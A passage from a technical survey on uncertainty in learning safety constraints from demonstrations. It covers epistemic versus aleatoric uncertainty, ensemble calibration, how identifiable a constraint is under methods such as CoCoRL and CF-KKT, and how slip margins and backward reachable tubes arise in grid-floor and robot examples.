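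"Epistemic" is just as ambiguous. It can mean how uncertain the model's parameters are, or how much a prediction's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. If a learner has learned everything about X and nothing about the far corner, its parameters are still very uncertain, but more data would not change its prediction about X.

Even the mutual information term is only an estimate of that long-run fall, and it can be a poor one. In the earlier Beta(1, 1) case, the learner has no evidence about the fraction of days on which a gate is open. The total entropy is 0.693 nats and the mutual information is 0.193. Unlimited observation would remove all 0.693 nats if the gate is in fact always open, but nothing if it is open on exactly half the days. The 0.193 is an average over all the fractions that the learner considers possible.

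The proposed replacement is the decision-based measure from the previous section, the expected loss h of the best available action. With p_n the prediction after n observations of an unknown quantity z, and π a policy for collecting further data, the part that data can remove is

$$\text{reducible} \;=\; h[p_n(z)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,h[p_\infty(z)]\,\big] .$$

This quantity is well defined given a loss, a learning method and a way of collecting data. Whether the same uncertainty is reducible may depend on π. Nobody has infinite data, so the paper recommends estimating the reduction from a realistic number of further observations.

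It also reports that in active learning, choosing data by the old measure, mutual information, gave better predictions than choosing by total entropy, although total entropy better estimated the long-run reduction in the same set-ups. The paper's explanation is that mutual information approximates how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters, which matters more when a learner picks a few points at a time.

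### Two regions and a hidden coin

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the dependence on data collection, using a construction with two regions, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair coin J, tossed once. All the training data come from region 0, where every label is a fresh coin toss unrelated to J. The learner has to predict a label in region 1, where the label always equals J.

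After n observations D_n, with Y⋆ the label to be predicted, the mutual information term is

$$\mathrm{EU}(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, I(J;\, Y_\star \mid D_n) \,\big].$$

Observations in region 0 give no information about J, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit for every n. The aleatoric part is zero, since anyone who knew J would know the label. A single observation in region 1 would remove the whole bit.

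No classification of the uncertainty here can satisfy both definitions of epistemic uncertainty. All of it is epistemic if we define epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information term. But none of it vanishes with more training data, so under the second definition it would all have to be aleatoric, even though the aleatoric part is zero.

Young resolves this by asking what kind of data would help, which gives three classes.

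| Class | What reduces it | Example on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, within the stated model | Whether the next step slips |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More of the same data | Whether three detours around X were a coincidence |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Only data from a different source | Whether X or Y is the forbidden cell, when every demonstrator takes the detour |

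The result still holds when labels in region 1 aren't perfectly reliable. If each label there differs from J one time in ten, the epistemic part is 0.368 nats. Data from region 0 never reduce it, but ten observations in region 1 bring it below 0.0061 nats. The result also holds when a small share of the training data comes from region 1. If that share is one observation in 10,000, at least a quarter of the epistemic part remains after 7,800 observations.

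### A cell that nobody has a reason to enter

Young's example is about labels, but it also applies to constraints. Suppose the floor also has a cell Z, five steps from the route at the end of a side passage. Visiting Z adds ten steps and earns nothing, so nobody who wants to reach the goal goes there, whether or not Z is forbidden.

For perfectly optimal demonstrators, this is exactly Young's case, and the learner's belief about Z never changes. With noisy demonstrators, it changes very slowly. If the reward is −1 per step and β = 1, a path into Z is e⁻¹⁰ times as probable as the direct route, so each demonstration that avoids Z multiplies the odds that Z is forbidden by about 1.000045. A learner that starts out 50% sure that Z is forbidden is 51.1% sure after a thousand such demonstrations, and would need roughly 51,000 to reach odds of ten to one.

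A different task settles the matter much faster. Suppose the new goal lies behind Z, and the way through Z is six steps shorter than the way round. If a demonstrator deliberately walks through, a hard constraint on Z is out of the question. If the demonstrator goes round, that one path multiplies the odds by 1 + e⁶, about 404. (Which constraints demonstrations can single out in general is the subject of the next section.)

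A single figure for epistemic uncertainty doesn't show which of these two remedies a system needs. The usual checks won't reveal the problem either. If half of all cells like Z are forbidden, a prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated, so recalibration can't improve it.

### When data add epistemic uncertainty

Data can even turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a gate is open on half the days, at random, and the colour of a lamp beside it, green or red, shows whether it is open. The agent doesn't know which colour means "open". Before it looks at the lamp, knowing this code would not help it predict the gate, so its 1 bit of uncertainty is all aleatoric. After it sees a green lamp, it still has 1 bit of uncertainty, but knowing the code would now tell it whether the gate is open, so that uncertainty is all epistemic. Young gives the abstract version of this example,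 with three binary variables.

The general rule is an identity for how much an additional observation O lowers the epistemic part on average:

$$\Delta\mathrm{EU}(O) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, I(J;\,O \mid D_n) \;-\; I(J;\,O \mid D_n,\,Y_\star) \,\big].$$

The first term is the information the observation gives about J, and the second is the information it would give to someone who already knew the answer Y⋆. If observations from the training region look the same whatever J is, the first term is zero, and more such observations can only leave the epistemic part unchanged or raise it.

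Young checked this on a problem with two candidate curves that behave alike in the training region but vary by different amounts outside it. As the number of training points rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic term at a point just outside the region rose at every step, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. More data sharpened each candidate's prediction, which made the candidates easier to tell apart at that point, but it didn't help determine which was right. The effect was small, and farther out it was too small to measure.

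The identity also gives a way to test whether data from the same source can lower the epistemic term. A statistically significant fall in that term shows that they can. With the false-alarm rate set at 5% or less, the test detected a fall in all ten runs on a problem where such data were useful and in none of the ten runs on a problem where they were useless. A flat curve doesn't show that the data are useless, since slow learning also looks flat. The test also requires a full list of hypotheses with their prior probabilities, which a neural constraint network doesn't provide.

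### What disagreement between networks measures

Young shows that in two opposite situations the disagreement between networks has nothing to do with the mutual information it is supposed to estimate.

In the first situation, training fully determines the prediction. In the two-region problem with one unreliable label in ten, half the models in a correct sample would predict 0.1 and half 0.9, which gives the true value of 0.368 nats. But a network trained on many such problems, with J tossed again for each one, does best by predicting 0.5. All the networks learn this, so they agree. Young trained eight small networks this way and repeated the experiment ten times. The estimate fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

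In the second, the data leave the prediction open. Young considers linear models with more parameters than data points, trained from random starting weights with standard deviation α. Training never changes the part of the weights that the data don't touch, so the models disagree about a new case only because they started in different places. If the right prior has standard deviation τ, the variance of their predictions is wrong by a factor of

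$$(\alpha/\tau)^2 .$$

Starting weights twice the correct size give four times the correct variance, and weights half the correct size give a quarter of it. Ensembles of 256 models with 60 parameters and 20 data points matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

ICRL trains on one fixed set of demonstrations, so it is probably closer to the second case. If no demonstration or nominal trajectory comes near Z, the outputs there depend on the starting weights and on how each network generalises. But real networks are not linear, and Young's theorem doesn't give the size of the error. A known remedy, in principle, is to draw the starting weights from the prior and anchor training to them, so that the ensemble becomes a sample from the posterior.

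Young didn't test dropout, which UAICRL uses, but simple arithmetic raises a similar worry. Suppose ten units each add 0.2 to the log-odds that an action is allowed, and dropout rescales the surviving units to keep the average at 2. With the same weights and data, the variance of the log-odds is 0.044 if each unit drops out with probability 0.1, and 0.4, nine times as large, if the probability is 0.5. Retraining at the new rate would change the weights and perhaps narrow the gap, but the calculation doesn't include the number of demonstrations. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that the dropout rate, batch size, learning rate and initialisation all affect an ensemble's diversity, and that people usually choose them without considering diversity.

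### Benchmarks

Tests on standard methods also support this view. According to ICLR Blogposts, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) compared the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of twelve methods, including deep ensembles, Gaussian processes and evidential networks. For every method, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999, so they put cases in nearly the same order. Aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, and the two were also about equally good at predicting where human labellers disagreed.

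One likely reason is that networks give flatter probabilities on unfamiliar inputs, which raises the average entropy within each network even where the real labels are not noisy. A high correlation could also arise if the noisy cases happened to be the unfamiliar ones, but that wouldn't explain why each estimate worked about equally well for the task meant for the other. The benchmark also found that the best estimator for detecting wrong answers was not the best for deciding when to abstain, although the two tasks sound almost the same.

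These were prediction tasks with no policy or constraint, but the results still matter for the second view, which relies on separate estimates to trigger different remedies. If the two estimates rise and fall together, an agent that asks for demonstrations when one is high and slows down when the other is high will usually do both or neither.

### Keeping the distinction

Defenders of the two-way division can accept most of this and still keep the two terms. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, maintain that the two kinds differ in origin and meaning, provided that engineers state their assumptions. They note that the two usually occur together. Wind, for example, is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from limited records, so the model of the randomness is itself uncertain.

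*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever an experiment could reduce, so what counts as epistemic depends on which experiments are available. The paper is about language models, where the experiment may be a clarifying question to the user. For a robot on the floor, the available experiments might be another demonstration of the same task, a demonstration with a new goal, or a question about Z. Uncertainty about whether Z is forbidden counts as irreducible if only the first is possible, and as epistemic otherwise.

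Young anticipates the objection that nobody believes the strict definition, and that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data. That reading already makes the term relative to a source of data, which is Young's own conclusion. Young also argues that software still uses the strict definition, whatever people say they believe. Programs resample uncertain cases from the same source, and researchers validate an estimator by showing that its estimate of epistemic uncertainty falls as the dataset grows.

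The other reply is to correct the estimates. JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, adjusts a trained ensemble with two constants. If network m gives log-odds f_m and the average over the networks is f̄, the adjusted log-odds are

$$f_m' = \frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2\, f_m}{c_1}.$$

A larger c₁ makes every network's predictions less confident, and a larger c₂ moves the networks' predictions further apart. The method picks the pair of values that makes the labels in a separate calibration set most probable. The table shows the average probability of "allowed" for two networks in two situations.

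| Setting | Both log-odds are 2 | Log-odds are 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment (c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1) | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Less sure (c₁ = 2, c₂ = 1) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Further apart (c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2) | 0.88 | 0.56 |

Ordinary calibration uses a single constant for total uncertainty, so it can't lower confidence where the networks disagree without also lowering it where they agree. With two constants, Heiss and colleagues reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% in text classification, and an ensemble of five networks could outperform a conventionally calibrated one of fifty. These predictive gains are good evidence that balancing the two parts is worthwhile.

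It is weaker evidence that each part is now correct. Heiss and colleagues show that, with more training data, their epistemic estimate fell on all six datasets for the larger ensembles and on five of six for the smaller ones, while their aleatoric estimate showed no clear trend. Young objects to this kind of validation because it can detect only the uncertainty that more of the same data removes.

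Constraint inference also lacks the calibration set that the method needs. Demonstrations supply examples of allowed actions but no confirmed examples of forbidden ones. On such data, the best fit pushes the networks' predictions as close to certainty as possible for every action already predicted to be probably allowed, so c₁ shrinks towards zero. Someone would have to label some forbidden actions as well, and the labelled cases would have to include cells like Z for the calibration to be reliable there.

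## Do more demonstrations remove doubt about a constraint?

Repeating a demonstration settles some doubts about a constraint and leaves others exactly where they were. Take the floor with the four-step shortcut through X and the six-step detour, keep the side passage that ends at Z, and add a third route to the goal, eight steps long, through a cell L. The demonstrators are perfectly optimal and all take the six-step detour. Four constraints explain this equally well: the forbidden cells may be X alone, X and L, X and Z, or all three. Under each of them the detour is the best permitted route and has a probability of 1, and so does a series of a thousand detours. For any two of these constraints, Bayes' rule gives

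$$\frac{p(C_1\mid D)}{p(C_2\mid D)}=\frac{p(C_1)}{p(C_2)},$$

however large D is. Each further cell that nobody has a reason to enter doubles the number of tied constraints, so twenty such cells leave more than a million. A constraint that demonstrations of a given kind can't single out, however many there are, is unidentified.

Careless demonstrators break some of these ties, though much more slowly for a remote cell like Z than for L. If β = 1 and only X is forbidden, a demonstrator takes the eight-step route through L 12% of the time, so each demonstration that avoids L multiplies the odds that L is forbidden by about 1.135. After 24 such demonstrations, a learner that started at 50% is more than 95% sure. At β = 5 it would need about 65,000, because better demonstrators rarely take routes they don't need, even when those routes are allowed.

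Methods that return a single constraint need their own rule for choosing among the constraints that still fit the demonstrations equally well, and the two usual rules err in opposite directions.

### The smallest constraint

One way to keep a constraint small is to add prohibitions one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry do. For ten detours at β = 1, the log-likelihood is −21.4 with no constraint, −1.3 with X forbidden, and 0 with X and L forbidden. The procedure adds X first because forbidding it raises the log-likelihood by far the most. Forbidding L as well raises it by only 1.3.

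If the procedure stops after X, it returns the smallest constraint that explains the detours. If it continues for as long as the likelihood rises, it also forbids L, and eventually every cell that a noisy demonstrator might have entered but didn't. This may be why the literature describes the same family of methods in two ways. According to *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023), many methods use maximum entropy to find the most concise constraint and so avoid excessive caution. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) criticize Scobee and Sastry's method and its successors for often forbidding everything the demonstrators didn't do.

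The smallest constraint allows L and Z. This is a sensible guess if prohibitions are rare. If one cell in ten is forbidden, for example, "allowed" is correct for nine out of ten cells like Z. But Z gets the same label as the detour cells, which demonstrators have crossed a thousand times, so a robot sent to Z would enter it without caution.

The smallest constraint may not even be unique. If the shortcut runs through two cells, X₁ and X₂, forbidding either one explains the detours.

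### Forbidding whatever nobody demonstrated

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, break the ties the other way. Their method, CoCoRL, describes a policy π by its feature expectations **f**(π), the average discounted totals of chosen features over a run. It then permits only policies whose features are a weighted average of the demonstrators':

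$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi:\ \mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i),\quad \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i=1\Big\}.$$

If the cost is a weighted sum of features, the cost of such a mixture is the average of the demonstrators' costs, weighted as in the mixture, so it can't exceed a budget that all of them stayed within. Unlike most other methods, CoCoRL doesn't require knowledge of the demonstrators' rewards.

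For example, suppose there is no discounting and a rule limits wet and narrow cells to a combined average of six per run. One demonstrator enters no such cells, the second enters four wet ones, and the third enters four narrow ones. CoCoRL permits only the policies in the triangle with these three points as corners. That includes a policy with two wet and two narrow cells, but excludes one with three of each, which also obeys the rule. The triangle covers 44% of what the rule permits, and repeating the same three policies a million times wouldn't enlarge it. Adding two demonstrators, one with six wet cells and one with six narrow ones, would extend it to everything the rule permits.

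Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than 𝒮 can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside 𝒮, there is some constraint that the policy violates and under which all the demonstrators are optimal. CoCoRL's caution is therefore justified for an agent that must never risk a violation. However, the proof shows only that a policy outside 𝒮 might be unsafe, whereas the learned constraint forbids every such policy.

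Their theorems also distinguish demonstrations with different rewards from repeated runs of one policy. If the true safe set has three corners, 244 demonstrations with different rewards give a 95% probability that the learned set contains the best permitted policy. With 100 corners, about 15,200 are needed. This assumes exactly optimal demonstrators with linear rewards, drawn from the same distribution as the agent's own. Repeated runs of one policy only improve the estimate of its features. With two features, one constraint, three policies and γ = 0.9, about 4,100 runs per policy keep any excess over the budget below 0.1 with 95% probability. Lowering that limit to 0.05 takes four times as many runs.

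In 10 × 10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells of limited use, CoCoRL always produced safe policies, and their returns approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. In a driving simulation, it learned from left and right turns at an intersection and then had to go straight. It drove safely but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns. When the safe set was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car stood still before the intersection.

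Kim and colleagues object that a learner that can only repeat old behaviour can do very badly on a new task. The table compares the two rules with a posterior whose prior gives each cell a 10% chance of being forbidden.

| Cell | Smallest constraint | Undemonstrated is forbidden | Posterior probability of "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Allowed | Allowed | 0 |
| X | Forbidden | Forbidden | 1 |
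| L | Allowed | Forbidden | 0.1 |
| Z | Allowed | Forbidden | 0.1 |

The posterior keeps the doubt about L and Z visible, although the figure of 0.1 comes entirely from the prior.

A learner can also leave a cell undecided when the demonstrations don't settle whether it is forbidden. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) sample trajectories that are better by the demonstrator's objective than the recorded ones. An optimal demonstrator would have preferred these, so each must break the constraint somewhere. An integer program then finds forbidden regions consistent with both the safe and the unsafe trajectories, and the method identifies cells that are guaranteed to be forbidden. If the only undecided cell on an unsafe trajectory is X, then X is certainly forbidden. If there are two, X₁ and X₂, the learner can conclude that at least one is forbidden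 but can't be certain about either.

### Several tasks with one constraint

A different task gives demonstrators a reason to go somewhere else. Kim and colleagues use demonstrations of K tasks with known rewards and one shared constraint. Their method alternates between training a policy π_k for each task and choosing a cost function c from a class of candidates. Leaving out a regularising term, it chooses the cost that maximises

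$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_k,c)-J(\pi^E_k,c)\Big],$$

where J is the expected total cost of a run and π^E_k is the demonstrators' policy for task k. The first term rewards prohibitions that the learner's policies break. The second penalises any prohibition that a demonstrator of any task broke, so one demonstrator who walks through L for a good reason counts against forbidding it everywhere.

The main test was a maze for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot could pass through the walls at a cost of 1 per step, but the demonstrators had learned not to. They performed ten tasks, from two starting positions to goals in the right-hand column. A network trained on a single task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking their average or maximum didn't help, probably because each one classified the areas its own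 task didn't visit as forbidden. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls.

Exact recovery would take far more. Kim and colleagues treat the constraint as a flat boundary in the space of visit frequencies, with one dimension per state-action pair. Just as two points determine a line in a plane, determining this boundary takes as many distinct demonstrator policies as the space has dimensions. On a 10 × 10 floor with four moves, that is 400 policies. Each must be optimal, use its whole allowance, and not be a mixture of the others. In the example with wet and narrow cells, policies at (5, 1) and (2, 4) would determine the limit of six. A policy at (4, 0) wouldn't help, because its demonstrator didn't need the full allowance.

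They therefore settle for good average performance on new tasks of the same kind. If the learner chooses among |F| candidate constraints and runs last T steps, the number of tasks it needs to estimate every candidate's average excess cost within e, with probability 1 − δ, is of the order

$$K \approx \frac{(2T)^2}{e^2}\,\log\frac{|F|}{\delta}.$$

For a thousand candidates, an error of 0.1 per step and δ = 0.05, this is about 4,000 tasks, up to a constant factor. With a million candidates, it rises only to about 6,700. The guarantee is of limited use for a robot whose tasks change. If none of the earlier tasks led towards Z, good average performance on them is weak evidence of how the robot will perform on its first delivery there.

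### Choosing where the next demonstration starts and ends

Choosing starts and goals at random wastes demonstrations on places where the constraint is already clear. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* presents a method that chooses them to avoid this and learns from contact with obstacles. A demonstrator who takes the shortest permitted path around an obstacle touches its edge, and the points of contact show where the edge is and which way it faces.

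The method fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to the contact points and draws several possible constraints from it. It finds the point of greatest overall uncertainty on each constraint's boundary, then places a start and a goal on opposite sides so that the shortest path between them should bend around that point. The demonstrator supplies the path, the method refits the distribution, and the cycle repeats. The baseline used randomly chosen starts and goals. The error counts below are calculated from the reported accuracies.

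| Simulated system and constraint | Points tested | Errors, chosen starts and goals | Errors, random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first constraint | 2,500 | 1 | 53 |
| Wheeled robot, second constraint | 2,500 | 0 | 22 |
| Wheeled robot, third constraint | 2,500 | 11 | 127 |
| Quadcopter | 27,000 | about 219 | about 1,558 |

On the wheeled robot, the gain came mostly near the edges of the obstacles, which the method targeted. However, the conditions were favourable because the dynamics were known and deterministic, and the demonstrators minimised a known cost. On a slippery floor, a demonstrator might keep some distance from an obstacle's edge, and the method could then place the edge too far out.

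Queries can be risky. The method requires a query's start and goal to be likely enough to be safe, but the minimum probability is only 0.55 for most of them and 0.3 for some starting points. These thresholds are harmless in a simulation, but they would have to be much higher with a person on a real floor, which would rule out some of the most informative queries.

### What exploration can settle

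Sometimes the learner doesn't know the dynamics and has to explore. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give up the search for the one true constraint and estimate the whole set of cost functions that explain the demonstrator's policy with as few prohibitions as possible. They prove that for every cost c in the true set there is a cost ĉ in the estimated set with

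$$|c-\hat c| \le \gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)V^c\big| + \zeta\left[\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big|(P-\hat P)\hat V^r\big| + \frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}\,\big|(\pi_E-\hat\pi_E)\,P\,V^r\big|\right].$$

P contains the true transition probabilities and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. V^c and V^r are expected future cost and reward, hats mark estimates, and ζ sets how heavily the cost penalises an action that would earn more than the demonstrator's. The first two terms come from errors in estimating the dynamics, and the last from errors in estimating the demonstrator's policy. For a hard constraint, V^c is zero, so the first term vanishes, but errors in the dynamics still enter through the second. At γ = 0.9, the two fractions are 18 and 17.1, so a small error of either kind can cause a large error in the cost.

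Both kinds of error shrink with data. The learner counts where each action leads and what the demonstrator does in each state, and its error bound falls with the square root of the number of observations. This requires more than a fixed set of recordings, since the learner has to observe a demonstrator's action in every state it visits. The first of two exploration strategies, BEAR, heads for states where the bound is still wide. With S states and A actions, it reaches an accuracy Δ in cumulative cost, apart from logarithmic factors, after at most

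$$n \approx \frac{\sigma^2 S A}{(1-\gamma)^2\Delta^2}$$

samples. Halving Δ quadruples this number. The factor σ itself contains 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about a million. It also grows when a forbidden action would have earned only slightly more than the demonstrator's choice. These are worst-case figures, and real problems may need far fewer samples. The second strategy, PCSE, saves samples by exploring only with policies that could still be optimal.

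The bound has no term for the choice between members of the set, and exploration does not narrow that choice. Yue and colleagues saw this effect when they compared six exploration strategies on four grids where one move in twenty was random. PCSE needed the fewest samples, and the learned policies approached the demonstrators' performance. But on two of the grids, the overlap between inferred and true constraints levelled off below 1. The method missed some real constraints because they did not affect the demonstrators' optimal behaviour.

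### Reasoning from paths that nobody took

Trying out forbidden actions would answer many of these questions, but it is often unacceptable. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents CF-KKT, a method that gets some of the same information from safe demonstrations alone. CF-KKT first learns the dynamics from the demonstrations. It then randomly changes the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and predicts the reward, including what the agent could still collect afterwards. If the altered path has a higher predicted reward than the original, the method labels it as a violation.

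If every step of the better path were allowed, the demonstrator could have followed it and then continued in the best permitted way. That would make a permitted path better than the optimal one, which is a contradiction, so at least one step must be forbidden. On the grid, this means that the shortcut through X, which reaches the goal two steps sooner, contains a forbidden step.

UAICRL also trains on generated paths, but it labels each path by the generator that produced it. CF-KKT's labels follow from the known reward and the assumption that the demonstrators are optimal. The labels add no new evidence, but they let a neural network learn what the demonstrations and these assumptions already imply. The strict proof requires the true dynamics, the true future value and a globally optimal demonstrator, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice. CF-KKT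 also can't help with L or Z, because a path through either one earns less reward than the detour, so CF-KKT never labels it.

In four mazes, the overlap between learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received recordings that might contain violations. For every method, Zhang and colleagues marked the 15% of positions with the highest predicted cost as forbidden. The score therefore measures how well each method located the forbidden region, but not whether it could infer the region's size.

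On five simulated robots, CF-KKT learned its constraint from 50,000 recorded demonstrator steps, while ICSDICE had another 200,000 steps from other policies. CF-KKT reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8%. On one four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per thousand steps, and the return fell from 1,257 to 1,130. On another, violations fell from 82.3 to 15.3, and the return rose from 2,265 to 2,449.

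Knowing the form of the constraint can reduce doubt more than any of these techniques. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the constraint was a wall and estimated its position from a single demonstration. The estimate was −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, against a true value of −3 in both cases, so the approach isn't always accurate. Kim and colleagues likewise recovered a speed limit and a position limit from one task each when they restricted the candidates to linear functions of speed or position. When only one or two numbers are unknown, a demonstrator who presses against the limit can provide enough information to determine them. The assumed form then determines the constraint everywhere else, including places that no demonstrator went near.

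### What a learner should report

For each open question, a learner can take two candidate constraints that disagree about it and calculate how differently demonstrators would behave under them:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid C_1)\,\log\frac{P(\tau\mid C_1)}{P(\tau\mid C_2)}.$$

This is the average evidence per demonstration when C₁ is true. Dividing log 19 (about 2.94) by this average gives the approximate number of demonstrations that take the learner from even odds to 95% confidence in C₁. If the average is zero for the current task, repeating the task provides no evidence, and a rule that collects demonstrations until confidence is high enough will never stop. The learner can then search for a start and a goal that give a positive value.

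| Open question | Repeating the same task | What else would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is L forbidden, if β = 1? | About 24 more detours | A task with a much shorter route through L |
| Is L forbidden, if β = 5? | About 65,000 more detours | The same task |
| Is it X or Y, on the slippery floor? | Never | A task whose best route passes through Y but not X |
| Is a cell forbidden if forbidden cells surround it? | Never | No permitted demonstration, but perhaps a direct question |
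| Is the cost 1 with a budget of 0.05, or 2 with a budget of 0.1? | Never | Nothing, since both permit the same policies |
| Will the next step slip? | Never | Nothing, within the model |

The last three questions differ in how much they matter. The surrounded cell matters only if somebody removes a barrier, and the scale of the cost never affects which policies are permitted. The agent can't predict the slip, but it can still choose a route where a slip does less damage.

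The first two rows use the same cell and the same recorded paths, and differ only in the assumed value of β. A learner that assumes demonstrators are more careless than they are will become certain about whether L is constrained after a couple of dozen detours, even though those detours provide almost no evidence.

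## Can a noisy or cautious demonstrator be told apart from a constraint?

A learner can see which places demonstrators avoid, but a rule isn't the only possible reason. People also avoid places where they might slip into something worse or be unable to stop in time. Whether the learner can infer the reason from the recordings depends mostly on what else it knows, such as how slippery the floor is, who was walking and what they stood to gain.

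### A margin on a slippery floor

Suppose an open floor has one forbidden cell, Y. A step lands on the intended cell 92% of the time, and on each of that cell's four neighbours 2% of the time. The demonstrators refuse any step with more than a 1% risk of ending in Y, so they never aim for Y or the four cells beside it. If a learner ignores slips, it marks all five cells as forbidden.

Suppose a planner that does allow for slipping receives this constraint and applies the same 1% limit. It avoids 13 cells: the five marked cells and every cell beside them. With the true constraint, it would have avoided only five. It gives up the other eight because it allows for the same slips twice. If another learner were trained on recordings of this planner, the next planner would avoid 25 cells. In general, k margins around one cell cover 2k² + 2k + 1 cells, including the original.

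The double margin matters most in narrow places. In a corridor three cells wide between two forbidden areas, demonstrators walk down the middle. The learner marks both side cells as forbidden. The planner then gives the middle a 4% risk and avoids the corridor, even though demonstrators have used it a thousand times.

The margin leaves one trace in the data, which is that demonstrators sometimes slide into it but never slide into Y from the steps they choose. A walk with five steps that each carry a 2% risk of sliding into the margin enters it about one time in ten. If the learner treats the constraint as hard and records where people land, it will eventually have to unmark the four cells. A neural network that compares how often the policy and the demonstrators visit each cell may not unmark them, because the demonstrators visit them so rarely.

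Knowing the slip probabilities helps, but it isn't enough to tell caution from a constraint. Even with the algorithm of McPherson and colleagues, which judges chosen steps by their risk, two explanations fit every choice in the example. Either only Y is forbidden and people accept less than a 2% risk, or all five cells are forbidden and people accept 4% or more. Demonstrations on a dry day, when nobody slips, would separate the two explanations, because people who care only about Y would then walk right beside it when that is the shortest way, whatever risk they tolerate.

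Another remedy is to make the policy in the ICRL loop as cautious as the demonstrators, for instance with a limit on CVaR, because the constraint has to account for any caution the policy lacks. With an equally cautious policy, a constraint on Y alone reproduces the margin. But the unconstrained first policy lowers the feasibility of all five cells at once, and only a term that discourages unnecessary prohibitions can raise it again.

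### Stopping distance

A margin can arise without any randomness. A robot moving at speed v with maximum braking b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 2 metres per second, that is 0.5 metres with braking of 4 m/s² and 2 metres with braking of 1 m/s². A robot heading straight for a wall from within its stopping distance will hit it, although it hasn't reached the wall yet.

Control engineers call the states in which the failure has already happened the failure set, $\mathcal F$. The larger set of states from which failure is inevitable is the backward reachable tube:

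$$\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)=\{s:\ \text{whatever the robot does, some disturbance leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal F\}.$$

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that under idealised conditions, constraint learning recovers the tube instead of the failure set. A demonstrator who never fails can't ever enter the tube, so forbidding the tube or only the failure set leaves the same best policies. In their proof, the learner compares how often an unconstrained policy visits each state, ρ₀(s), with how often the demonstrators do, ρ_E(s). The best classifier gives the state a cost of

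$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)} ,$$

which is infinite wherever the demonstrators never go. If they visit every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the infinite region is exactly the tube.

With limited recordings, a rarely visited state looks the same as a forbidden one. If demonstrators spend 0.01% of their time in a state, a sample of a thousand independent states has a 90% chance of missing it. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of several tasks improve coverage.

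They tested the theory on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, using the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues and about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions of the car. The agile version could reverse at up to 0.9, and the sluggish one at only 0.1. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, so only the agile car could always back away from the obstacle. The agile car's tube therefore nearly matched the obstacle, and the sluggish car's was much larger. In both cases the learned constraint resembled the tube, with errors that they attribute to limited coverage. They suggest that earlier studies missed the effect because those studies mostly used agile robots.

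The grid's five-cell margin is not a tube in this sense, because someone who has slid into a cell beside Y can still walk away safely, even under the worst possible disturbance that the definition assumes. The demonstrators avoid those cells because a 2% risk is more than they accept, so the margin depends on their tolerance as well as on the floor.

### Moving the constraint to another robot

As long as the robot stays the same, learning the tube does no harm and may help, because a planner that can rule out states from which failure is unavoidable has fewer policies to search. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned constraint of this kind to train a safety filter, which corrects a controller's unsafe actions. In four simulated systems, the filter performed about as well as one trained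 with the true safety labels.

The constraint can cause problems when a different robot uses it. If the demonstrators needed 2 metres to stop, a robot that can stop in 0.5 metres will keep four times as far from the wall as it has to. By contrast, a constraint learned from a very agile robot is almost the same as the failure set, so a sluggish robot can use it safely if its planner accounts for the robot's stopping distance.

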